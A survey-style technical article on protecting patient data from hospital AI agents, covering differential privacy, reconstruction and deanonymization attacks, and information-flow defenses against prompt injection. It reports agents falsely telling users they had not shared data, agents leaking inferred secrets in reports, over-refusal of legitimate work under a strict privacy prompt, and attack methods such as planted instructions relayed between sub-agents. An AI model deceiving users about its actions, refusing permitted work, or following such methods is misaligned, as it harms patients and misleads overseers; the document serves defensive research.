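| Every possible group | 2<sup>n</sup> | All but at most 4E |
| Random groups | Proportional to n | With high probability, all but a number proportional to E² |

In the first attack, the attacker picks any list of guesses that fits all the answers. With 100 patients and answers off by at most 5, a list that was wrong about more than 20 patients would be wrong in the same direction about at least 11, for example by marking them "no" when the truth is "yes". One query counted the "yes" values among exactly those 11, and its answer was at least 6. The list implies a count of 0, which is more than 5 away, so it doesn't fit. Any list that fits is therefore right about at least 80 patients.

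Nobody can send 2<sup>100</sup> queries, but the second attack is practical. The number of queries it needs grows only in proportion to the number of patients, and a standard optimization method finds the guesses quickly. The attack recovers most of the secrets if the error is well below the square root of the number of patients, which is about 71 for 5,000 patients.

A random group contains about half the database, so every one of these queries would pass a minimum group size rule. The result shifted attention from finding the one query that reveals a secret to limiting what all the answers reveal together, and it showed roughly how much noise that requires. According to Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, it led directly to the definition of differential privacy, which appeared in 2006.

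They also warn that a system can prevent reconstruction without protecting privacy. For example, a hospital could answer every query using records from the same random half of its patients. No attacker could then recover 75% of the secrets, but the answers might reveal everything about the patients in that half.

### A guarantee for each person

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what the asker sees. Let D be the patient database and D′ the same database with one person's data added or removed. A method M of answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

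Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. When ε is 0.1, no output can be more than about 11% more likely with a patient's data than without it. When ε is 1, an output can be up to about 2.7 times as likely, and when ε is 10, about 22,000 times, which is hardly a limit. Many systems also include a small number δ (delta), which allows for rare outputs that break the limit.

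The Laplace mechanism achieves this for a count. Suppose an agent asks how many patients complained of a double charge in March. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The mechanism adds random noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e<sup>ε</sup> for each unit away from zero. If the system returns 47, that answer was only e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely with a true count of 41 as with a true count of 40. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

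Privacy losses add up over queries, so the hospital sets a privacy budget, the total loss it allows before it stops answering. If the billing agent has a budget of 1 and uses 0.1 per query, it gets ten answers, each with a typical error of about 14. It could notice complaints rising from 40 to 150, but not from 40 to 50. If it needs 1,000 answers from the same budget, it can use only 0.001 on each.

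| Queries from a budget of 1 | Privacy loss per query | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,414 |

An error of 1,414 hardly matters in a count of 500,000 patients, but it makes a count of 40 complaints useless. If the hospital accepts a δ of one in a million, a finer method of adding up the losses allows a loss of about 0.006 per query, which cuts the error for 1,000 queries to about 240. Such methods help only when the loss per query is small. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, calculates that for 100 answers with a loss of 3 or more each, even the best possible method gives a total almost equal to the plain sum.

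Without a budget, the noise would offer little protection. An agent could repeat one query 10,000 times in five hours and average the answers. If the noise were fresh each time, the typical error would fall from 14 to 0.14.

An agent cannot weaken the guarantee by calculating anything from the noisy answers, however good it is at inference. This is an advantage over query auditing, which has to keep track of what the asker already knows.

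### The attacks on Diffix

Aircloak promised that its commercial system, Diffix, would allow unlimited queries with little noise. The noise was "sticky", meaning the same question always got the same answer, so averaging repeated answers didn't remove it. Part of the noise depended on the wording of the query and part on which people it covered. Diffix also suppressed very small counts.

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, found that the noise itself leaked secrets. Their attack subtracts one count from another. The first covers people who fit part of the victim's description and have the secret, and the second adds a condition that excludes the victim. If the victim doesn't have the secret, both counts cover the same people, so much of the noise is identical and cancels out. The difference then stays almost unchanged when both counts get an extra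 condition that excludes no one, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults. If the victim does have the secret, the groups differ by one person, and the difference varies more with each such condition.

The researchers correctly inferred the secrets of 87% to 97% of the people they tested across four datasets, using their own copy of the Diffix mechanism. The attack took a median of 304 queries per person. Another version used at most 32 queries and was right 91.7% of the time, though it could target only 55.4% of people. An agent sending 2,000 queries an hour would send 32 in about a minute.

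Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, ran a version of the 2003 attack on the real Diffix system, during a contest in which Aircloak paid for successful attacks. They knew the client numbers in a table of bank loans and wanted to learn which loans had a certain status. Diffix added more noise for each condition in a query, so they needed a way to select random groups using few conditions. They did arithmetic on each client number and selected clients by a digit of the result. They ran 3,500 queries on each of four ranges of clients, which contained 73 to 142 loans each, and correctly inferred the status of every loan. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, well below the square root of the number of loans in even the smallest range.

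Aircloak fixed the weaknesses that researchers reported in Diffix, but researchers soon automated the search for new ones. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) describes a program that starts with random sets of 100 queries, keeps the sets that best predict a person's secret, and varies them over many rounds. The secret is a yes or no chosen at random, so guessing would be right half the time. An attacker with similar data from elsewhere was right 78% to 80% of the time against Diffix, and about 85% against the noise mechanism of TableBuilder, the Australian statistics bureau's census tool. An attacker who knew the whole database except the one secret was right 88% to 92% of the time against Diffix and 97% to 99% against TableBuilder's mechanism.

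*QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) made the search for attacks 18 times faster and ran it against Diffix with Aircloak's fixes in place. The attacks it found were still correct about 75% to 84% of the time. *Diffix Elm* (2022), a later version, no longer lets users choose which people a count includes. This blocks the known attacks but also removes much of what made the system useful.

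Creţu and colleagues also attacked a simple system with Laplace noise and a fixed total budget. The table compares the best known attack with the highest success rate that the definition permits, e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>).

| Total budget | Highest success rate permitted | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | About 70% |
| 5 | 99.3% | About 96% |
| 10 | 99.995% | About 99.6% |

With a budget of 1, knowing the rest of the database didn't help the attacker, who was still right about 69% of the time. But a budget of 10 protected the secret less well than Diffix did in the same tests. A supplier's statement that its tool is differentially private therefore means little without the total budget.

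### Who holds the budget

If each agent has its own budget, agents that pool their answers can cause more privacy loss than any one budget allows. Ten sub-agents with a budget of 1 each could together cause a privacy loss of 10. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for privacy budgets on the web, distinguishes a guarantee against each asker from a guarantee against all askers together, and the first assumes that askers don't deliberately collude. The budget therefore has to cover everyone, as the shared query history does, and a single program has to deduct each query's privacy loss before answering it.

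A shared budget can run out much faster than the limit on exact totals. If each query uses 0.1 of a budget of 1, a single hijacked agent could exhaust it with ten queries in about 18 seconds, so each agent again needs a quota. *LAPRAS* (2026) splits the budget between queries it predicts and unexpected ones, keeps a reserve, and halts when the reserve falls below a set minimum.

Stopping queries when the budget runs out preserves the privacy guarantee, but it is inconvenient for an organization that needs figures every month. Stevanoski and colleagues report that Amazon's data clean room and LinkedIn's Audience Engagements reset their budgets regularly, such as every month, which can invalidate the guarantee in the long run. Twelve monthly budgets of 1 add up to 12 for a patient whose data stay in the database all year.

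A system can also give each document its own budget and stop using the document once that budget is used up. Zhang describes a design like this, MURAG, for models that answer questions from private documents. The system keeps running but loses its most useful documents first, so its answers may get worse without anyone noticing.

For the billing agent's monthly figures, the hospital could use its privacy budget once, to add noise to a fixed table of complaints by department. If each patient counts in only one cell, the whole table uses no more of the budget than a single count would. With a budget of 1, each cell then has a typical error of only 1.4, and every agent can read the table as often as it likes without using more of the budget. The noise is worth adding even to a fixed table, because *DeSIA* (2025) demonstrates an attack that infers private information about people from a limited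 set of fixed statistics.

### What agents lose in accuracy

Several recent systems give agents query tools that add noise to their results. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) converts hospital text into a database and uses a language model to translate plain-language questions into queries. It can release exact data to people authorized to see them and noisy counts to others, which fits well with access tiers.

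The way a query is written can change how much noise it needs. Suppose someone asks how many patients got a certain drug from a cardiologist. One query might use a table that links a single cardiologist to hundreds of prescriptions, so changing one record could shift the answer by hundreds. Another might use hospital visits, each linked to only a few drug orders. Both give the same true count, but the second needs far less noise. PIMENTO found a correct query with the least noise in 75.3% of cases, up to 45 percentage points more than other methods. In the other cases, the answer was noisier than necessary or the query was wrong, and noise makes a wrong query harder to spot.

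*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often noise leads to the wrong risk class, averaged over eight kinds of task. The ranges below cover three kinds of noise and three ways of dividing the same budget.

| Average total budget | Wrong risk class |
|---|---|
| 31.25 | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 6.25 | 0.4% to 2.7% |
| 1.25 | 2.2% to 10.2% |
| 0.62 | 3.6% to 15.7% |

An error rate of 2.2% might be acceptable for some work, and the budget of 1.25 is small enough to provide meaningful privacy protection. Dividing the budget well evidently matters almost as much as its size.

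The results for free text are much worse. One system that Zhang surveys splits the retrieved documents into groups, has the model propose the next word from each group, and releases a noisy majority choice. It needed a privacy budget of at least 10 per answer to mostly outperform the same model without any documents. A newer method that releases noisy keywords needed about 2. At 10 per answer, the guarantee for 100 answers is a privacy loss of up to 1,000, which is no protection in practice. These guarantees also cover one document at a time, so a loss of 10 per document can mean a loss of 200 for a patient with twenty documents.

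Some developers have a language model check queries instead of setting a privacy budget. In *Query, Don't Train* (2025), an agent can get only averages over two or more patients from health records, and a second language model checks each query against rules, including limits on overlapping queries. A minimum of two patients is a very weak protection. The second model may catch many attempts to get around this minimum, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on what the answers reveal together.

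### One person's exact record

Noise protects people whose records are combined into a total, but it is useless when a task requires one person's exact record. The patient with the disputed scan wants to know whether the hospital charged her once or twice. If the agent used a whole budget of 1 on a noisy count of her charges, it would pick the right answer about 70% of the time. A budget of 5 would raise that to about 96%, but a snooper with the same tool could learn as much about her.

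No method can avoid this. As Zhang points out, a system that doesn't hold a patient's invoice can never display it. The definition therefore allows a system that does hold the invoice to display it with a probability of at most δ, however large ε is. A tool that attaches its source documents to a noisy answer breaks the guarantee for the same reason.

The billing agent therefore has to read the real invoice through the tier for named records, with a task template and a log entry. Reading it doesn't weaken the protection that noisy totals give other patients, because differential privacy's guarantee for each person holds even if the asker knows everyone else's data.

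## Can an agent infer what it was never shown?

Query auditing and added noise protect figures that a database calculates. But an agent also reads mail, rotas, notes and web pages, and it can combine them to work out a fact that none of them contains. Database researchers call this the inference problem. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the example of government contracts. The names of companies and agencies are public, but the fact that a particular company works for a particular agency may be secret. A reader might work it out from a travel claim, a visitor list and a job advertisement, each of which they were allowed to see.

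### Listing the dependencies

The classical remedy is to list which facts determine which others and check the access rules against that list. A table has a dependency X → Y if any two rows with the same X also have the same Y. Suppose a hospital lets all staff see job grades but hides salaries, and everyone on the same grade earns the same. Then grade → salary holds, and a nurse on grade 6 can infer every other grade 6 nurse's salary from her own. A checking program would flag this dependency because the grade is less restricted than the salary it determines. The hospital can then hide the grades as well.

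Dependencies can also form a chain across tables. The hospital might hide which psychiatrist treats a patient but show the patient's appointment, which lists a room number, and the room plan, which lists the psychiatrist's name. DISSECT, a tool that SRI International built in the 1990s, searched a database's structure for pairs of tables connected by both a restricted link and an unrestricted route. A person then had to judge whether the two revealed the same information. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveys this field of research.

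The method is hard to apply even inside one database. Hiding one item can open a new path to another, according to Ashby and colleagues, and nobody has a fast general method for hiding as little as possible while still covering every dependency. Much of the research also assumes a closed world, in which the database contains everything a person uses to draw the inference. Ashby and colleagues acknowledge that people also use common knowledge and common sense.

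Mail and notes make sense only with such knowledge. A colleague on the ward can infer a good deal from "Same room as last Thursday, and please keep it off the board." Nobody has a list of the dependencies behind a sentence like that, but a language model doesn't need one because it has already learned a great many of them from its training text.

### The cost of putting a name back

Removing names from records has never protected people completely. Zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population, as *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) notes. Most people were protected because matching the records took skilled labor. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested in three settings whether agents can do that work.

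Ko and colleagues began with two famous data releases, one of which was a set of Netflix film ratings published without names. In 2008, two researchers had shown how to match those ratings to public reviews. Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 Netflix users at random, took a few ratings from one of them, blurred the stars and dates, and asked an agent to find that user among the 1,000. The agent had a plain-language instruction and could run code, but it couldn't search the web. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found 99.0% of users and Claude 4.5 found 97.3%, about the same as the 2008 method. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2% and Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, while the older method found 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on how much it let the dates differ. Only GPT-5 clearly beat the older method, and only with two ratings, but neither agent needed a specialist to design a matching formula.

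The other release was AOL's log of its users' web searches. The researchers chose 40 long search histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and gave them to a Gemini agent with web access. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. The researchers had picked promising histories out of some 1.6 million, so most people's searches would be harder to trace.

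For a controlled test, the researchers built pairs of invented tables, one identified and one anonymous, with ten people in each. Exactly one person appeared in both. The tables shared five columns, two of which had rare values that could identify that person. The researchers kept the data the same and varied the request among an ordinary business question, a request to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and a request to find one particular person. They then repeated the test with a system prompt that told the agent not to identify anybody.

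| Request | Model | Person identified | Same, with privacy prompt | Task score out of 100 | Same, with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 82 | 75 |
| Ordinary question | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 87 | 77 |
| Ordinary question | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 97 | 92 |
| Find anyone in both | o4-mini | 48% | 7% | 73 | 63 |
| Find anyone in both | GPT-5 | 85% | 0% | 85 | 79 |
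| Find anyone in both | Claude 4.5 | 92% | 7% | 98 | 82 |
| Find one person | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77 | 60 |
| Find one person | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87 | 82 |
| Find one person | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99 | 45 |

The ordinary questions matter most to a hospital because nobody had asked the agent to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 did so in about three out of four cases. When the shared columns held times and places, such as when people started work or entered a restricted area, it identified the person in 70% of cases, and the other two models did so in 25%. A random pairing would be right 1% of the time. But real tables are much longer, and they may have no person in common or several people with similar records.

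The privacy prompt worked well, but it lowered task scores by 5 to 54 points. The score fell most for Claude 4.5, which began to refuse legitimate comparisons along with improper ones. The prompt would also probably restrain only an agent that identifies people because it is trying to be helpful, not a misaligned one.

The last setting was people's conversations with AI systems. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing names and publication titles, and a Gemini agent identified six of them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, using ordinary tools and a few plain-language prompts. Ko and colleagues also tried to identify people from 30 private ChatGPT conversations and identified one person. Most conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

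In a larger study, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had an agent search the web for each person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. In a separate test, they searched about 89,000 accounts for the ones that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. When they tuned the system so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts. An adapted version of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1%.

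These users had not tried very hard to stay anonymous, so the success rates would probably be lower for people who try harder. Two other results also apply to a hospital. Shrinking the pool from 89,000 people to 1,000 raised the share found from 55% to 68%, with 90% of answers correct. A hospital's patients on a given day are a small pool. People who had written more were also much easier to find. When the researchers matched film fans across forums, they found 3.1% of those with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

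An agent can also invade someone's privacy without finding a name. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of four agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy. They also cite a test on anonymized court decisions in which even the best models struggled to identify the people involved. This suggests that carefully removing details can still work for some documents.

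### Ordinary office work

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that combine sources during a routine task. In one example, an assistant prepares an expense report for its user's manager. It finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. In the report, the assistant tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job.

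The researchers wrote 1,000 such tasks. In each, two to five tools returned information the task required along with a fragment of a secret, and no single fragment was enough to reveal the secret. Across six models, the agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the secret in 88.6%. Warnings in the prompt raised a combined score for usefulness and discretion by only about 3.4 points out of 100. Every task contained a secret by design, so these figures don't measure how often such situations arise in real offices.

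### Three sources and one patient

Suppose the hospital asks the billing agent whether patients are often charged twice for the same operation. No patient has complained, so the agent gets only rows without names. It can also search the web and read the staff rota, which is open to everyone at the hospital. While checking an unusual charge for reattaching a finger, it finds a local newspaper story about Tom Hale, a baker who lost a finger in a dough mixer over the weekend and is grateful to his surgeon, Dr. Okafor.

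| Source | What the agent learns | Rows that could be Hale's |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice rows for March | The hospital reattached six fingers | 6 |
| Local paper | Hale's operation was on the weekend of 7 and 8 March, and Okafor performed it | 2 |
| Staff rota | Okafor worked on Sunday but not on Saturday | 1 |

The remaining row is "finger reattachment with treatment for alcohol withdrawal". The agent has learned something about Hale that the hospital would never have let it look up, though the access log contains only two permitted reads and a web search.

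A list of dependencies would not have prevented this inference. The hospital could have recorded that a surgeon and a date identify an operation, but it had no reason to expect the newspaper story and couldn't have restricted it anyway. The agent may also be wrong, since if Okafor operated on Hale at another hospital that weekend, it has attached a stranger's drinking problem to Hale's name.

Against an agent with these sources, the tier of rows without names protects some patients much less than others. A routine blood test on a busy Monday remains hard to trace, because 200 other patients may have identical rows. A row for a rare operation, or for any treatment that made the news, is close to a named record. The hospital can count how many patients share each combination of date, procedure and amount, but this gives only an upper limit on the protection, because every further source the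 agent reads can split the groups again, as the rota did.

### Treat the rows as named, or limit the sources?

The simplest response is to move exact rows into the tier for named records. The billing agent would then need a complaint from a particular patient to see them, so it couldn't use them to answer the question about double charges. An ordinary program can compare the rows instead and give the agent the number of probable duplicates in each department.

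If the agent has to see individual rows, the hospital can make them less precise. According to Ashby and colleagues, the US Census Bureau removes records with extreme values, merges exact values into ranges and adds noise before it releases records about individuals. The hospital could give the week instead of the date, and "hand surgery" instead of the exact operation. Hale's row would then be one of perhaps forty, and the rota would no longer help identify it. The agent would be less able to explain an odd charge, but a clerk could look up the few cases that matter.

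Another option is to limit which sources one task may combine, using a task template that lists the few sources the agent may use. The question about double charges doesn't require the rota, so its template would leave it out. A list of forbidden combinations would fail for the same reason as a list of dependencies, since nobody can foresee them all.

This limit helps only when the agent can do its task without the dangerous source. In the tasks that Qiao and colleagues wrote, the agent needed every source that held a fragment of the secret, so a template would have allowed them all. The limit also has to cover the agent's memory and its sub-agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes tests in which several agents each held a harmless part of a private fact, and someone could piece the fact together by questioning them in turn. Agents that tried to guess the asker's aim leaked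 less but also did worse at legitimate work. Agents that consulted one another before answering balanced the two better.

A database project called LOCK Data Views tried a similar limit decades ago. It recorded which files it had used to answer each query and tightened access once those files together could reveal something restricted. Ashby and colleagues thought such tracking might be too cumbersome in practice, and it did not stop users from pooling what they had learned. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, lists how to limit combined knowledge among the main unresolved problems. In the survey by Lahjouji and Colaco, only information-flow control, which tracks data after an agent has read it, covers leaks of this kind.

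The hospital can also block web searches with a network rule, which works whatever the agent intends. A billing agent hardly needs to search the web. Without the newspaper, the agent would have had the six rows but no name. The rule also prevents leaks through the searches themselves, since a search for "baker finger accident alcohol" reveals something about Hale to the search company. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks that combined private company documents with web searches, then had another model try to recover private facts from the searches alone. It succeeded at least partly in 34.0% of tasks when the agent was one small model. Specially training the agent cut this to 6.5% and also made its answers more accurate.

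An agent that can't search the web can still have information about the outside world. A patient's letter may mention the accident, and a model may have learned about well-known people in training. The agents in the Netflix test had no web access either, because the researchers supplied the data to match.

For the billing agent, the hospital should first block web searches, because that has almost no downside. It should then use coarse rows for general questions and treat exact rows as named data. A medical researcher's agent is harder to accommodate, because it may need both exact rows and the published literature. The hospital could split that work into two sessions, so that the one with web access never receives a row.

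### Does an inference harm anyone?

One could object that an inference harms nobody until the agent uses or discloses it. Clerks draw conclusions about patients all the time, and hospitals don't try to prevent this. The objection has some merit, since Hale loses very little if the agent works out that Hale had alcohol withdrawal but does nothing with the fact and keeps no note of it.

But an agent can disclose its inferences in places nobody checks for leaks. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that agents disclosed too much mainly in tickets, comments and handoffs to colleagues, and less in the original records. The billing agent might add "alcohol problem, may dispute the bill" to a ticket to help the next clerk, and everyone who handles the ticket would then see it.

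An agent's choices can also give a secret away. In one test in *AgentTell* (2026), an agent opened a website's guide for premium customers, which revealed the user's subscription type to the website. The agent then told the user it had not shared this. Agents gave such false assurances in 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which they leaked something, so asking the billing agent is not a reliable way to find out whether it has disclosed anything.

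*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an agent's behavior to infer what it remembers about its user. The attacker makes ordinary requests that leave a choice open. If the agent suggests vegetarian restaurants and later orders vegetarian catering, the attacker concludes that the user doesn't eat meat. Without any access to the stored records, the attack recovered more than six times as much about the user as the best alternative, by the paper's measure.

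A hospital that steps in only at the moment of disclosure must also be able to recognize the secret. Hale's diagnosis did not come from a restricted file, so a filter that looks for text copied from such files would miss it. For now, the agent's written reasoning may help the hospital spot the secret. When Qiao and colleagues turned on reasoning in four models, the secret appeared in the reasoning text in 82.4% of cases. A misaligned agent might leave the secret out of that text and still act on it.

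## Can data be stopped from leaving once an agent has read it?

Information-flow control can stop a secret from leaving without having to detect it. It labels data by sensitivity and source, and restricts where the agent may send anything derived from that data. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced control.

Permission to read data does not include permission to send it elsewhere. For example, a clerk may read a patient's invoice but may not mail it to a newspaper. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. Limiting the agent's network connections only partly prevents leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the network allows email, a hijacked agent can put the data into a plausible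 email.

### The dangerous combination

The risk is greatest when one agent has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. The leasing scheme of Parkinson and colleagues forbids this combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three. The billing agent has all three, and data can leave through more than its replies. If the agent can load an image from the web or show a clerk a link to click, the web address can carry data out.

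Meta advises in its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in any session: read untrusted input, access private data, and change data or communicate externally. Like the leasing scheme, the rule would stop the billing agent from answering complaints by itself. It also protects only against attacks by outsiders, since a misaligned agent could send data out without instructions from a stranger's letter.

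### From a restricted note to an email

Suppose a patient, Ms. Reed, disputes a bill for a therapy session. A billing reviewer who is allowed to read psychiatric notes gives the dispute to an agent, so the agent can open the note from that session. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that could track the note after the agent opens it. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether an outsider could have written it.

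| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Reed's letter | Reed, clerk, reviewer | No |
| Invoice | Reed, clerk, reviewer | Yes |
| Psychiatric note | Psychiatrist, reviewer | Yes |
| Email drafted from all four | Reviewer | No |

The last row follows from the others. Only someone who may read every source may read the result, so the software takes the people that all the lists have in common:

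readers(draft) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

The draft is untrusted because one of its sources is untrusted. The software can't determine which sources the model relied on, so it gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything in the model's context.

The agent now asks to email the draft to Reed. Before the email tool runs, ordinary code checks whether every recipient is on the draft's list of readers. Reed isn't, so the code blocks the email. It would block the email even if the draft contained only "The session took place, so the charge stands," because the agent learned that from the note. The reviewer can read the draft and decide whether to send it.

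A second check is whether untrusted text could have influenced the agent's decision to act. If the agent had never opened the note, the email would pass the first check because Reed would be on the list. But the agent read her letter before it decided to send the email, and an instruction in the letter could have caused that decision, so under a strict policy the code would still block the email. An agent that can't answer a letter after reading it isn't very useful, and the main designs differ in how they avoid this problem.

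### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. The planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. For a complaint about a double charge, the program might fetch the patient's letter, use the second model to extract the disputed date, look up that day's invoices, and email the result to the address in the complaint file. The second model reads the letter but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value came from, and can check a policy before every tool call.

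An instruction in the letter to send another patient's notes can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the letter. The letter can still affect the values in the program, for instance by causing the second model to report the wrong date. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that such designs work poorly when the untrusted text itself specifies the steps. An insurer's letter that explains which forms to submit, and in what order, would be a problem for CaMeL.

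*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to sub-agents. Across 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, and 0.2% when every agent used it. The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The main agent never obeyed the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the sub-agent that sends messages. That sub-agent treats such requests as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

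The fix is to pass a sub-agent its request and its data separately. The interpreter rejects any request that contains text derived from a tool's output, and the sub-agent's planning model never sees the data. With this fix, none of the 4,745 attacks succeeded. GPT-5.5 also resisted all of them without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

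Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, without any policies on where data may go, success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) switched on such policies for a set of banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's success rate halved to 37.5%.

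### Hiding only what would restrict the agent

FIDES lets the planning model work step by step and read most results. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, the software stores it and shows the planner only a name, such as "letter 1". The planner can pass the letter to another tool by name without reading it. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the letter, with the answer restricted to yes or no. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner read the answer and still send an email afterwards.

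Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four kinds. Adding policy checks alone cut this to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's gain over the ordinary agent with checks was about twice as large. Both models are now old, and the CaMeL results suggest that task completion would drop less with newer ones.

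*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, in which a screening program estimates before each step which parts of the conversation the agent needs. The software combines the labels of only those parts and blanks out everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one. Suppose the billing agent has read Reed's psychiatric note and Reed then asks when the office opens. The screening program marks the note as irrelevant, the software hides it, and the agent can answer her directly. If the note was relevant after all, the agent writes a worse answer but can't leak the note, because it can't see it.

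When a step would still break the policy, RTBAS asks the user. In 629 attack tests, it blocked every attack that violated the policy, although it didn't track one attack because the researchers had labelled the text containing it as trusted. Without attacks, RTBAS completed 7.4% to 10% fewer tasks, depending on the screener.

### Outsiders who ask politely

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied leaks that involve no planted instructions. In one scenario, an assistant named Jane holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. Emily shares a page of true and false statements about Mark's health and asks Jane to delete the false ones. Jane never writes anything sensitive, but Emily can infer that the remaining statements are true.

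Detailed privacy instructions didn't prevent this, because the agent didn't treat the cleanup as a request for information. The attack obtained 75.6% of the protected items under one set of instructions that told the agent to verify identity and consent. A related attack, which asked the agent to fill in its section of a shared document, obtained 52.2%.

FLOWSEAL puts a program between the agent and its tools to log which protected records the agent has read. When the agent then writes to anyone the records' owner hasn't approved, a separate model compares those records with the proposed text and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so Emily can't persuade it. Leaks fell to 2.3% for the cleanup trick and 0.5% for the shared document.

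| System | Attacks or leaks without it | With it | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in every agent | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on another benchmark |
| FIDES | 152 attacks | 0 | 50%, down from 84% |
| RTBAS | 27%, if the developer only repeats the request after untrusted text | No policy violations | 7.4% to 10% lower |
| FLOWSEAL | 52.2%, with privacy instructions only | 0.5% | 72.4%, up from 44.7% |

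The systems in the table can't be ranked against each other because their tests used different models, tasks and attacks. FLOWSEAL looks best on completed tasks partly because it was compared with instructions so strict that the agent failed most ordinary requests. With simpler instructions, the agent completed 75.9% of these requests and leaked less than with the strict ones, but the attack using the shared document still extracted 31.8% of the protected items.

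### When nothing may leave

Once an agent has read one restricted note, everything it writes inherits the note's label, and after a day's work the software may block every message. Security researchers call this tendency of labels to spread "label creep." In an extreme case, Shim and colleagues replaced FLOWSEAL's checking model with a rule that blocked every message to an unapproved recipient. Hardly anything leaked, but the agent completed none of its tasks.

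Agents that work for days make this worse. When software condenses a long conversation into a summary, a single untrusted letter can make the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately. Labels can also get lost. In tests cited by Shah and Kathrotia, 48 of 49 combinations of memory systems and models kept a claim in memory but dropped the limits on its use. The hospital therefore has to store the label with every saved note. It should also handle a psychiatric note in a separate session, so that the note's label doesn't restrict the agent's other work.

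Most designs leave the remaining cases to a person. In a set of 37 privacy tests, one version of RTBAS completed 40% of tasks if the user refused every request for approval, and 83% if the user allowed them all. That difference encourages approval fatigue. RTBAS asks less often than a system that requires approval for every tool call, with needless requests in 8.1% of tests instead of 29.7%. Under FLOWSEAL, by contrast, the agent asked for consent too rarely. This was the main reason it shared records in only 32.7% of cases where their owner was willing to consent, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defenses.

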